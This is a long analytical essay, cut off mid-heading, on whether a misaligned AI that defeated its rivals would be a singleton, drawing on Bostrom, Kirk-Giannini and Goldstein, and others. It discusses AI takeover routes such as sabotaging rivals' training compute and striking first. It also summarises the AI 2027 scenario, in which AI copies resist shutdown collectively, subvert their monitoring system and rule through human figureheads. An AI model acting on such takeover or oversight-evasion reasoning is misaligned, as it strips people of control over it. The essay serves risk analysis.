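# The singleton concept and its application to a misaligned AI

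## Where the idea comes from and why it is asked of AI

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency stands at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this sense in the late 1990s; in set theory it means a set with exactly one member. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a machine could be a singleton. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence mostly have in mind a single AI that has taken control of the world and has nobody left to oppose it. It isn't obvious that such an AI would fit the concept, because defeating every opponent may be different from permanently governing the whole world as one agency.

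### Goals and the motive for removing rivals

A misaligned AI is an AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended in ways that affect its behaviour. An AI can be misaligned without malice or malfunction. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) imagined people asking a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. The machine is doing what its goal requires. Its makers wanted the solution as a step towards other things, but they made it the machine's overriding goal.

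That mistake involves the distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants as a means. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. Making paperclips is its final goal, and it wants steel, electricity and factories only as a means to that. Greater intelligence would help it find steel but need not lead it to care about something more sensible. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the argument in Bostrom's later book, calls this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that cognitive ability is largely independent of the final goals an intelligent system pursues.

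Different goals often require the same means. An AI that makes paperclips and one that proves theorems both need energy and computing power, and somebody could switch off either of them. If an AI's goal takes decades to carry out, anyone who could shut it down, rewrite it or take its resources during that time endangers the goal. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, starts from the idea that a powerful enough AI would gain by making sure that no other agent strong enough to stop it exists. This report calls any such agent or group, human or artificial, a rival.

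An AI's motive for world conquest depends largely on how long-term its goal is. An AI that only has to finish a task by this evening would gain little from conquering the world, and trying would probably interfere with the task. Even when the goal is long-term, other considerations can outweigh the motive, because an attack might fail or a bargain might take fewer resources. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein include the motive in their definition of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which covers only systems that already plan strategically and seek power. They don't try to prove that real systems would have it.

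### The history of the term

The usual starting point is Bostrom (2005), *What is a Singleton?*, a short note that a philosophy journal printed in 2006. A footnote there traces the idea to informal remarks of 2002, but Bostrom was already using the word in 1998. Bostrom (1998), *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, a mailing-list message from September of that year, describes a singleton as a power that faces no external competition and whose behaviour is constrained only by physical nature and its own standards. It also states a "singleton thesis", that a permanent singleton will form in the not-too-distant future. Two months later, in Bostrom (1998), *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, he was still looking for a really good definition. He wrote that the concept did not require a single mind and had more to do with global efficiency. As an example of what a singleton would rule out, he used the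 economist Robin Hanson's description of a race to colonise space that uses up most of what the colonists are racing for.

That worry about wasteful competition explains why the word "singleton" appears in the 2002 paper's appendix on evolution. Bostrom argues there that copyable minds could reproduce almost instantly, so selection among them would be fast and would favour those that devoted no resources to unproductive pursuits such as play. A society could protect its "hobbyists" by taxing everyone else, but it would then lose ground to societies that didn't, so the protection would last only if a single independent agent stood at the top. The paper thus presents the singleton as a possible remedy. It discusses the danger of badly programmed superintelligence separately, once among the causes of extinction and once among futures that achieve only a small part of what was possible, and doesn't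 use the word "singleton" in either place.

By 2005 the concept had become neutral, and Bostrom wrote that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral". All of them can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that many independent powers may be unable to solve. The chief danger is that a bad singleton has no neighbours. When one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform.

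Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) connected the singleton to AI takeover through the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the book's fifth chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), defines this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom asks whether any one project would get that far ahead, and then whether it would use its lead to form a singleton. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, since it may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones. For example, an AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself would not have had a decisive strategic advantage.

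### The singleton hypothesis

In the 2005 note, Bostrom defines the singleton hypothesis as the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. This is weaker than the 1998 thesis because it does not say that the singleton will form soon or be permanent. Bostrom calls the question open but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not.

Part of Bostrom's case is historical. Bands gave way to chiefdoms, then city-states, nation states and international organisations, and if the trend continues it ends in one unit. This extrapolation is loose, because the number of sovereign states has grown since 1945 and a trend towards larger units can stop at three or four of them. Bostrom also argues that surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI could all help a central power form and keep control, though he notes that cryptography could work against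 it. Demand for a singleton might grow if people come to see that only a singleton can end arms races; the League of Nations and the United Nations were both founded after world wars. But he adds that resistance might prevent one if its drawbacks seem to outweigh its benefits. Finally, a group with a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines to atomic precision, could use that lead to stop others from catching up.

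Bostrom also suggests that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever. I think the word "eventually" matters largely because of this possibility.

If a singleton would be permanent once formed, a small chance of one forming each century adds up. But only one of Bostrom's routes to a singleton could involve an AI that nobody controls. The singleton hypothesis could also come true through a world federation, which would not be evidence about misaligned AI.

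### One AI or many

Bostrom's argument for a single winner depends on how far the leading project is ahead of the next. According to Grace's summary, this lead ranged from a few months to a few years in some historical cases. If an AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days, a lead of that length would be more than enough. The leader could still win if the second project began its own rise before the first had finished, because when progress is accelerating, a project slightly behind in time can be far behind in ability. Slow diffusion of ideas widens the lead, and leaks and regulation can narrow it.

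An actor that has the advantage may not use it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world with it. Ben Walker's *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article drawn from Bostrom's chapter, gives reasons why an AI might behave differently. States seldom risk everything they have for an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might. A single coherent system would not fear internal splits, as human movements do. And a first strike in the 1940s would have killed enormous numbers of people, while a superintelligence might disarm its opponents without bloodshed. These reasons are not equally strong. The last depends more on the weapon than on who holds it, so a human government with the same weapon might be tempted too. The point about splits assumes that the AI is one agent and stays one, which needs a separate argument.

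Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling or leasing them than by hoarding them, and that a small group with better tools still does less research than the rest of the world. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. The leading developers now spend many times that sum, which shrinks the required jump in proportion, to a hundredfold at a hundred billion dollars. His more general point is less dated. Anyone who expects a single winner has to explain why AI would be an unusual technology, and the usual explanation is that AI can improve AI.

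The strength of that explanation depends on how quickly the leader improves and how long its lead is. Suppose the leader's ability doubles every *T* months through self-improvement, and the nearest rival follows the same path *L* months behind. The leader is then always 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the rival. With a three-month lead and a six-month doubling time, the factor is about 1.4, which is too small for conquest. If ability doubles every week, the same lead allows thirteen doublings, and the factor is over 8,000. A lead is therefore decisive only if it is much longer than the doubling time.

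Some proponents of a decisive lead expect that once AI does the work of AI research, any gap can only grow. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes this view as the "dominance doctrine". If the leader and the rival both double at the same steady rate, the absolute gap grows but the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio grows only if each doubling comes faster than the last, and if returns diminish, the rival catches up.

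Current evidence about the doubling time weakly favours several winners. Training a successor model commonly takes three to six months, and the supply of new chips and power stations depends on how fast people can build them. An AI that learned new skills while running, or improved the software around its model, could complete each round of improvement much faster, but nobody knows how far such improvement could go. The lead is also short. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close competitors at the frontier, and the best Chinese open-weight models trail by some months, although the leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released.

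The leader must also turn its ability into control before its rivals catch up. Winning elections or cornering markets would probably take too long, but sabotaging the computers on which rivals train their systems might be fast enough. Even so, intelligence may be hard to turn into force. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a newsletter essay, collects the objections that new weapons need physical experiments and that a victim may still be able to retaliate.

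Rivals might also ally against the front-runner. Daniel Kokotajlo, in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputes the common argument that other projects will be only slightly less powerful and that coalitions will form to offset the leader's technology. An AI that could defeat each rival separately might lose to four of them together, but only if they united in time. In the discussion under Grace's post, one reader offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as a case of a few hundred men with a decisive advantage. Another objected that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in large numbers. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find such allies too, and might win a war that looked from outside like one between human factions. I think the history supports him at least in showing that weaker parties do not reliably unite against a stronger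 one.

 

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the dispute its most exact form. In their simplest model, two AIs go through a takeoff of equal length, at the end of which each can plan an attack or a defence. The second starts later by a lag, *LT*. The first then needs a time *AT* to attack, and the second needs a time *DT* to defend itself. An attack permanently disempowers any AI that has no defence in place. One AI is left, therefore, exactly when

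*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

The length of the takeoff appears on both sides and cancels out. This conflicts with Bostrom's view that a fast takeoff matters a great deal, but less than it seems to, because an AI that comes out of takeoff far more capable will also attack faster, which shortens *AT* in the model.

The inequality favours the attacker, because the first AI wins if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, whatever the value of the other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose a lag of months, with attack and defence taking days, and get a probability of at least 0.92 that one AI remains. With an average lag of 15 units of time, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the probability falls to about 0.003. These numbers are illustrative, and they show that the result depends heavily on the inputs.

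Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein look to cybersecurity research for the inputs. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find only one flaw in a system, they will probably find different ones, and the attack succeeds. If the defender can find nearly all of them, the attack fails. They provisionally think it fairly likely that defence takes longer than attack, and fairly likely that the lag between projects does too. The second judgement looks doubtful for late 2026, because the field is crowded and, by their own account, more competing projects mean a shorter lag. The first is harder to dismiss, and it is enough by itself. A close race makes a runaway lead in intelligence less likely, but it offers little protection if the first strike works.

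A catastrophe does not require a single winner, since humans could also lose control in a multipolar world, one with several independent powers at the highest level. Amadori and colleagues include under their "extinction doctrine" both a sudden takeover by one system and a gradual surrender of economic and political functions to many systems.

### The argument in six steps

The claim that a misaligned AI would become a singleton, and that this would settle the future badly, is really a chain of claims. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's summary of Bostrom's next chapter, glosses "singleton" as being internally coordinated and having no opponents, and already there the two halves can come apart. Written out in full, the argument runs:

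1. A misaligned AI suppresses all its rivals.
2. It is then the single highest decision-making agency.
3. It can hold off threats from outside.
4. It remains one agency.
5. It keeps its goals.
6. Those goals fix the long-run future, for the worse.

Nobody has settled step 1, and the present race is close, which counts against some versions of it. From here on, we assume step 1 and call the AI that has completed it the lone AI, which leaves open whether it is a singleton. The other five steps need their own support, because an AI can beat all its rivals and still break up, change its goals or meet something from outside that it cannot stop.

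## The definition, part by part

Step 2 of the argument states that the lone AI is the single highest decision-making agency. Whether that is true depends on what such an agency must be able to do. In the 2005 note, Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, and adds that this agency would have two powers. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territorial allocation.

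### One agency at the highest level

A "world order" is an arrangement of the world, so strictly speaking a singleton is the state of affairs in which a machine or government is at the top, not the machine or government itself. Bostrom uses the term more loosely a few lines later, when he calls a friendly superintelligent machine a kind of singleton. The difference usually doesn't matter, but it can over time. A world order might outlast the agent that founded it if that agent hands its power to a successor, just as a monarchy outlasts its kings.

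Bostrom's "decision-making agency" could be a person, an organisation, or even a moral code that everybody follows, provided that the code produces coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour at the level of world society. A world market would not qualify because, although it affects prices everywhere, it has no goal and cannot change course when the results are bad. The EA Forum entry on singletons similarly requires humanity to behave "roughly like a coherent agent". A parliament acts as one body even though its members disagree about most things, because they accept the result of the vote.

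The word "single" applies only to the highest level, where nobody else can overrule a decision. A city council that closes a street is not at that level, because the national parliament can reopen it. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, made this clearer by writing of "only one independent decision-making power", which allows any number of dependent ones below it. In the discussion under Grace's post, one reader objected that a dominant AI could hardly be the only AI, because another might survive in some niche, and clearing all matter of hidden systems would be a huge job. Another reader, Sebastian Hagen, replied that it wouldn't have to be the only one, since it could watch the others and interfere only if they became too powerful. Hagen's reply fits the definition, which limits the number of supreme powers, not the number of minds.

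A government with divided powers is harder to classify. The American President, Congress and Supreme Court can block one another, and none is simply above the rest. They still form one agency as long as they have a procedure for settling disputes and people follow it. When that procedure failed in 1861, the country had two governments at the highest level.

### The two powers

Internal threats include coups, rebellions and splits among the rulers. External ones include other civilisations and, since Bostrom counts threats to the singleton's existence, perhaps also asteroids. The requirement to prevent *any* threat is more sensibly read as covering only the threats the agency is at all likely to face. Taken literally, it would rule out every singleton, because no agency can stop the universe from running out of usable energy. The narrower reading leaves the concept's boundary vague. A world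 state with a one-in-a-thousand risk of revolution each year looks secure to anyone alive, but its risk of revolution over a thousand years is about 63 per cent.

Taxation and territorial allocation make sense as examples, even in a definition that also covers machines, because they could help solve the problems that led Bostrom to the concept. Both let the agency decide who gets which resources. It could use taxes to protect the "hobbyists" in his argument about evolution from more efficient competitors, and it could allocate territory to stop a race to colonise space.

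How much else a singleton must control is less clear. Another reader of Grace's post suggested that a singleton could specialize in countering abrupt changes in evolution and have no other power. Paul Christiano answered that such a limited singleton would not be very important, and that he wasn't sure what it would mean. Christiano seems to be right, at least by the 2005 definition. To be supreme, the specialist would have to be able to stop any army, which would give it power over much more than evolution.

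### Who is within reach

Bostrom allows that the universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another. No ship or signal can travel faster than light, and the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so anything sent from Earth today would never reach the most distant galaxies. But a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach.

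The "world" in "world order" is therefore larger than a planet and includes everyone who could interfere. This clause prevents an agency from becoming a singleton by drawing its borders more narrowly. Without it, any state with firm control of its own territory could count as the singleton of that territory, since it controls the major features of its domain.

Bostrom's two conditions leave a gap. An alien civilisation 5,000 light years away is in causal contact with Earth, because its signals could arrive here. Yet it would be strange to conclude that its existence prevents anyone on Earth from being supreme this century. "Within reach" suggests a practical standard, under which whether a civilisation counts depends on technology. Reach can also be one-sided, and a civilisation that can get to Earth is a threat even if nobody on Earth can get to it. So an agency might control everything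 it has ever observed and still not know whether it is a singleton.

### The wordings compared

The 2017 edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a singleton more briefly, as a world order with "only one effective agency" at the highest level of decision-making. It omits the list of powers, leaving only the word "effective" to indicate them. Grace, summarising the 2014 edition, defines the singleton as a single global agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. Here the singleton is the agency itself, and the ability to solve such problems is part of the definition, whereas the 2005 note presents it as something all singletons have in common.

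*Superintelligence 8* has the loosest wording, "internally coordinated and having no opponents". It comes from a thought experiment about how much ability a patient agent, alert to existential risks, would need to take over much of the accessible universe if nobody opposed it. The agent would need surprisingly little, and human intelligence would be enough. Bostrom assumes there are no opponents or internal conflicts so that he can consider ability alone. As a general definition, this wording would include a united band of hunter-gatherers alone on a planet, even though one long drought could kill them all. The 2005 definition excludes them because they cannot prevent threats to their existence.

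The LessWrong wiki entry *Singleton* keeps both powers from the 2005 note. A common encyclopaedia wording is similar but adds that the singleton prevents threats "permanently", which changes the concept a good deal.

### Permanence is a further claim

In the 2005 note, Bostrom writes only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable". He explains that this could happen if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges from emerging. He does not suggest the same about external challenges.

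An agency that can prevent every threat today may not exist tomorrow. The voters of a world republic could dissolve it, or somebody could invent a weapon that its defences don't cover. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on Benjamin Ross Hoffman's website, nevertheless holds that "singletons are always stable", because an established singleton would have both the incentive and the ability to suppress any similarly powerful agent. It infers that only the fastest feasible path to a singleton matters, since the first singleton to form would block the other paths. But the definition includes the ability without the incentive, and suppressing newcomers wouldn't necessarily keep the singleton itself from breaking in two.

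How much of the future has a singleton depends on how likely singletons are to end, as well as how likely they are to form. Suppose that in each century without a singleton there is a chance *p* that one forms, and in each century with one there is a chance *q* that it ends. In the long run, a singleton exists for a fraction *p*/(*p* + *q*) of the time. If *q* is zero, the fraction is 1, however small *p* is. If *p* is 1 per cent and *q* is 4 per cent, the fraction is a fifth. A singleton would then almost certainly form at some point, as the singleton hypothesis predicts, but most of the future would be without one.

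Leaving permanence out of the definition also has a practical benefit. Suppose an AI ruled everything for ten thousand years and then split into warring parts. If the definition required permanence, that AI would never have been a singleton, and nobody could have known this during the ten thousand years. It would also be true by definition that a singleton stays united, so the term couldn't be used to ask whether one would.

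Permanence can still be argued for separately. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could probably keep it for at least millions of years if it wanted to. It could store copies of everything it needs all over the Earth, so that only a global event could stop it from rebuilding. It could also manufacture loyal AI systems in far greater numbers than any opposition, which would make surveillance easy. The main exception they give is alien civilisations, which might already be stronger at first contact. Usable resources will also run out eventually. Finnveden and colleagues argue only that such stability is feasible, and they assume that the institution wants to stay dominant, which Bostrom's definition does not require.

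### Having a power and using it

Both powers on Bostrom's list are abilities, which an agency can have without using. A parliament with the power to tax incomes still has that power if it sets the rate at zero. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life.

Whether such a machine is a singleton depends on how it would respond to a challenge. Suppose a group secretly starts to build a weapon that could destroy it. The machine is a singleton only if it could stop them, even if no such group ever appears. The world could be peaceful and have no visible ruler whether or not the machine had this ability.

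The two powers differ in how long they can go unused. An agency can keep the power to tax for centuries without using it, but it cannot prevent threats that it doesn't notice, so it has to keep watching for them. If it switched off its surveillance out of respect for privacy, it might soon lose the ability to prevent threats.

Self-imposed limits raise a related problem. A ruler who promises not to interfere with religion but could break the promise still has the power to interfere. But if the ruler builds an enforcement system that the ruler cannot override, that system now occupies the highest level on religious matters.

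### How a singleton could end an arms race

Bostrom attributes only one property to every singleton, the ability to solve global coordination problems. In such a problem, each party does what is best for itself given what the others do, and all of them end up worse off than they could have been. For example, two powers, A and B, might each have to decide whether to build more weapons. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

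| | B refrains | B arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each power gains one point by arming, whatever the other does. So both arm and get 1, although both would prefer the outcome in which they get 3. They are two points worse off even if no war follows. Promising to disarm doesn't help, because each power does better by breaking the promise.

Suppose an agency above the two powers fines either of them two points for arming. A power that arms alone then gets 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by refraining. If the other side has armed, arming brings 1 − 2 = −1, which is less than the 0 from refraining. Refraining is now the better choice in both cases. The fine works because it is larger than the one point that arming gains. If the agency detects arming only with probability *d*, the fine *F* must satisfy *dF* > 1, so better surveillance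 allows a smaller fine. An agency that catches one offender in four needs a fine of more than 4 points.

The agency also has to be able to collect the fine. A power that has just armed might refuse to pay and fight instead, so the agency can control the arms race only if it can also defeat threats to its supremacy. A treaty between A and B could specify the same fine, but B would have to collect it from A. *Seq Rerun Singletons Rule OK* summarises a 2008 post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made a similar comparison. He suggested that a singleton that did nothing nasty might be preferable to many competing agents whose only security was constant defence and deterrence.

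Independent powers solve some of these problems. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, with no authority ruling over them. Two powers that expect to face the same choice every year can also agree to refrain as long as the other does. Bostrom claims only that some coordination problems may be unsolvable for many independent agencies. A singleton would not necessarily solve them. LessWrong's entry states that a singleton would nullify an arms race, which is slightly too strong, because a cruel singleton could make its subjects arm against each other for entertainment.

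### World government, hegemony and decisive advantage

The concepts of world government and singleton overlap, but neither contains the other. Bostrom describes world government as one type of singleton among many, but his clause about space colonies excludes some world governments. A world government too weak to put down a rebellion is not a singleton either.

Hegemony is weaker than either. A hegemon is the leading state among several independent ones. Mid-nineteenth-century Britain had the strongest navy and great influence over world trade, but it could not have dictated how Russia taxed its peasants, and it did not prevent the rise of Germany and the United States. Political scientists often call a world with one dominant state unipolar. Such a world has no singleton if the other states can still refuse the dominant state's orders, because there are then several powers at the highest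 level.

A decisive strategic advantage is a means of creating a singleton. An AI with this advantage is, in the words of *Superintelligence*, "in a position to form a singleton", but it might not form one. A singleton can also form without anyone having this advantage, such as when equally strong states merge by treaty. Grace points out that the copies of one AI could together be far more capable than all of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different owners control them and they do not act as a unit.

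*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025) uses a related term, "strategic monopoly on power", for the complete power to shape the world's fate that a controlled artificial superintelligence (ASI) might give its owner. Such a monopoly would probably require a way around mutual assured destruction, in which any nuclear attacker can expect a devastating reply. Mutual assured destruction is also an obstacle to a singleton, because a state cannot prevent threats to its own existence as long as another state can destroy it in retaliation.

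### Lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues say that an important feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before and much less afterwards. One of their examples is human extinction, which does not require a singleton. In another, independent groups send waves of colonists in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently impossible, which would lock in the absence of a singleton.

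Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*, links the two ideas more closely. If there is a singleton under an artificial general intelligence, and its values are stable, those values are locked in. The lock-in is global if it applies to all life that originated on Earth. A singleton without stable values is not enough for lock-in. For example, a democratic world republic whose citizens keep changing their minds would be a singleton, but nobody could predict what it would value in a thousand years.

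Some definitions of lock-in refer to ability instead. EA Forum's *Value lock-in* describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". An AI might be able to rewrite its own values at any moment but be certain never to want to. Its values would not be locked in under the ability-based definition, since it could alter them, but they would be under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, because everybody can predict what they will be. Finnveden and colleagues avoid the ability-based version partly because it is hard to say what options an entity has when its makers designed it to dislike certain changes. Bostrom defines the singleton by its abilities, so the same difficulty arises there. An AI built never to use force against humans might be unable to stop a rebellion even if it had all the weapons it needed.

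### Three test cases

The United Nations is the easiest case to rule out, because the highest level of decision-making is still with its member states. Bostrom counts it, with the League of Nations, among the most ambitious attempts so far at "limited forms of world government". But any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its binding resolutions. Its members fund it, and its main penalty for those who fall far behind on their contributions is to suspend their vote in the General Assembly. Indonesia withdrew in 1965 and returned the following year, and the organisation could not have prevented either.

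Readers of Grace's post disagreed about whether the United States could have dominated the world during its nuclear monopoly of 1945–49. One thought it could have, by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third doubted that the Americans could have kept control after winning.

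Even if the first reader was right, the United States was not a singleton. At most, it could have acquired supremacy by fighting a terrible war. That is different from having supremacy and declining to use it, just as being able to learn French in a year is different from speaking it now. The United States had no control over Soviet taxes or territory. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1949.

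The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would have put nuclear technology under an international body linked to the United Nations. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the communist states would have been outvoted there. If the plan had succeeded, the new body would have solved one coordination problem, the nuclear arms race. It would have become a singleton if it could also have enforced its decisions against a large state with a conventional army, but it probably could not have done so without an army of its own.

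Finally, suppose that a world state governs all of Earth and that there is one independent colony on Mars. By Bostrom's clause this is not a singleton, but that depends on what makes the colony independent. If its five hundred people rely on Earth for spare parts, the world state could end their independence by stopping the next shipment. If it leaves them alone only because it sees no reason to interfere, it has power over Mars that it doesn't use, and there is a good case for calling it a singleton. But if the colony makes everything it needs and can shoot down whatever Earth sends, there are two powers at the highest level, even if Earth has a million times as many people. "Independent" is therefore best read as "able to stay independent against the world state's will".

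A colony can cross that line by growing, so a world state that wants to remain a singleton has a reason to act before the colony does. Finnveden and colleagues say that a dominant institution's surveillance might have to prevent others from settling uninhabited parts of space, as well as from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing institution.

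## The forms a singleton can take

Bostrom gives six examples of a singleton. In three of them, a single mind rules: a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a "transcending upload", which is a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced to superintelligence. The other three are a democratic world republic, a world whose advanced cultures have all come to hold the same values, and a world in which everyone follows one self-enforcing moral code. No single mind rules in these, so a singleton does not require one.

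### One agent and one agency

A single agent is one decision-maker with its own goals, such as a person. A single agency can consist of many agents who want different things, as long as something settles their final decisions. In a world republic, the voting rules do this, as they do in a parliament.

A dictatorship looks more like a single agent, but a dictator needs officials to collect taxes and soldiers to guard the borders, and the dictatorship acts as one agent only while they obey. A dictator who uploaded his mind could escape this dependence by replacing them with copies of himself. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century could shape the far future, describes a scenario in which Stalin uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with his copies.

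A superintelligent machine could likewise run its own police and army. Bostrom's example is a friendly machine, which is a singleton because nobody else is strong enough to threaten its existence or thwart its plans. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could be a singleton for the same reason.

### How a moral code could take over

Bostrom suggests that a moral code might tell its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. To see how such a code could spread, suppose there are 100 cities. The code bans certain weapons, and giving them up costs a city 20 units of income a year. It also tells followers to share their inventions only with one another. A city that follows the code gains 1 unit a year from the inventions of each other follower.

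If 10 cities follow the code, an eleventh would gain 10 units a year by joining and lose 20, so it stays out unless it believes in the code. If 30 follow it, the next city to join has a net gain of 10. Each city that joins makes membership more valuable to the next, and once 99 have joined, the last would have a net gain of 79. Only about the first twenty need some other reason to join, such as conviction or an agreement to start together.

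A city might also pretend to follow the code and keep its weapons. Suppose the others catch a cheat with probability *d* and stop sharing with it. With *n* other followers, an honest city gets *n* − 20 and a cheat can expect (1 − *d*)*n*, so honesty is the better choice if *dn* is more than 20. With 30 other followers, they must catch more than two cheats in three. With 99, about one in five is enough. Good monitoring therefore matters most early on, when the code has few followers.

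A code doesn't have to be good to spread this way. One that made every city build a useless pyramid would spread just as well if the pyramids cost 20 units a year. But a code can reach everybody without creating a singleton. If it only banned theft, the cities could all obey it and still go to war over a river, so it wouldn't coordinate world society as a whole, which Bostrom requires of a singleton.

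### Can agreement decide anything?

The convergence of values is the hardest of the six examples to accept. Bostrom counts the common values and everyone who holds them as an "agency" in a broad sense. But people who want the same thing may still fail to act together. The entry on shared agency in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) describes someone who has suffered many rude remarks and wonders whether they were a coincidence or a concerted effort. The remarks could be the same either way, but only a concerted effort would be the work of one agency.

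Suppose an asteroid is approaching and 200 cultures all want to deflect it. Half push it to the left and half to the right. Either plan would have worked alone, but together they cancel out and the asteroid hits. The cultures agreed on values, but their values didn't determine which way to push, so they needed a vote, a leader or a convention.

In Bostrom's defence, such cultures could easily set up a procedure, since they would all want the same result. They might not even need an institution if each could predict what the rest would do. For example, they might all know that everyone will adopt the first published plan. That shared expectation would be a decision procedure, even though nobody voted for it. Bostrom's broad sense of "agency" is reasonable as long as it requires working coordination and not just agreement about values.

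Cultures that agree on values can also end up fighting if their goals are agent-relative, meaning that each goal refers to its holder. Two cultures that each want glory for themselves above all have the same values in one sense, but those values would lead them to fight. Even cultures that agree on one goal for the world need a way to respond if one of them changes its mind and raises an army. A self-enforcing code includes such a response, which makes it a better candidate for a singleton than convergence alone.

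### A ruler that nobody notices

A singleton need not be monolithic. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, which contains many people and organisations pursuing their own ends. A machine that enforces only a few background conditions would leave the most room for such variety. For example, a hidden machine might rule a thousand city-states, of which one is a monarchy and another has abolished money, while preventing anyone from making a deadly virus. If somebody tried, the equipment would fail or the order for ingredients would get lost, and the inhabitants might live for generations without suspecting that they have a ruler.

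They would make almost all the decisions in this world. The machine would still be at the highest level because it would decide which matters to leave to them. LessWrong's entry similarly notes that a singleton can allow many forms of organisation within strict limits. Bostrom also warns against assuming that a singleton would have the usual faults of a large bureaucracy, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand its own powers. A machine might even increase the diversity of its world if that helped it achieve its goals.

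A misaligned AI could have the same reason to allow diversity. If it wanted scientific discoveries, it might keep a hundred competing schools of thought, and some of them might be human. It would have no reason to keep them once they stopped being useful.

### One system or many copies

The simplest form a misaligned AI could take is one program with one memory that makes every important decision itself. Even this AI would have to delegate if it spread far enough, probably to a copy or a subordinate. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so a machine there couldn't get instructions before every action.

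Companies already run many copies of one model, and a ruling AI might consist of such copies from the start. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs become misaligned. In the story, 400,000 copies of its model Agent-5 share a memory bank and work together as a "near-perfect hive mind". Copies of its predecessor, Agent-4, don't individually mind being shut down, but the collective tries to preserve itself. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures could similarly lead copies of uploaded human minds to form groups whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the whole.

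Kokotajlo counts copies with the same values as one mind. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined up to five companies, each running a million copies of each of its one to three smartest AIs, and concluded that about ten minds would decide almost everything. This is a good way to count sets of values, but it can overstate how well the copies act together. In the AI 2027 ending where OpenBrain slows down, its staff lock the shared memory bank, so half a million copies of Agent-4 have to communicate in human-readable English. The copies keep the same values but can no longer coordinate easily. A million copies are one agency only if they can act together, and whether they would keep doing so after a victory is a separate question.

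### Human figureheads

A ruling AI could also leave human governments in place. By mid-2028 in AI 2027, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, and it has subverted the system meant to monitor it. About a year later, presidents and managers still do their jobs, but only as a formality. An observer who counted about 200 independent states would wrongly conclude that the world was still multipolar.

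Whoever is at the highest level may not have the title or sign the laws, so the test is what would happen if the formal ruler refused to approve a decision. Every British law needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, and Parliament would probably not tolerate a refusal now. At the end of 2027 in the scenario, humans could probably still switch Agent-5 off, so it isn't supreme, however much influence it has. By late 2029, everyone knows that the AIs would win any fight, so supreme power has passed to them without a coup or a new constitution.

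An AI with long-term goals would have a reason to rule in this way for a while. A footnote in AI 2027 explains that Agent-5 cares more about reliability than speed. If it started colonising space a few years late, it would lose only a tiny part of what it could eventually reach, while an early coup might fail and make it lose everything.

### Why two AIs might compromise

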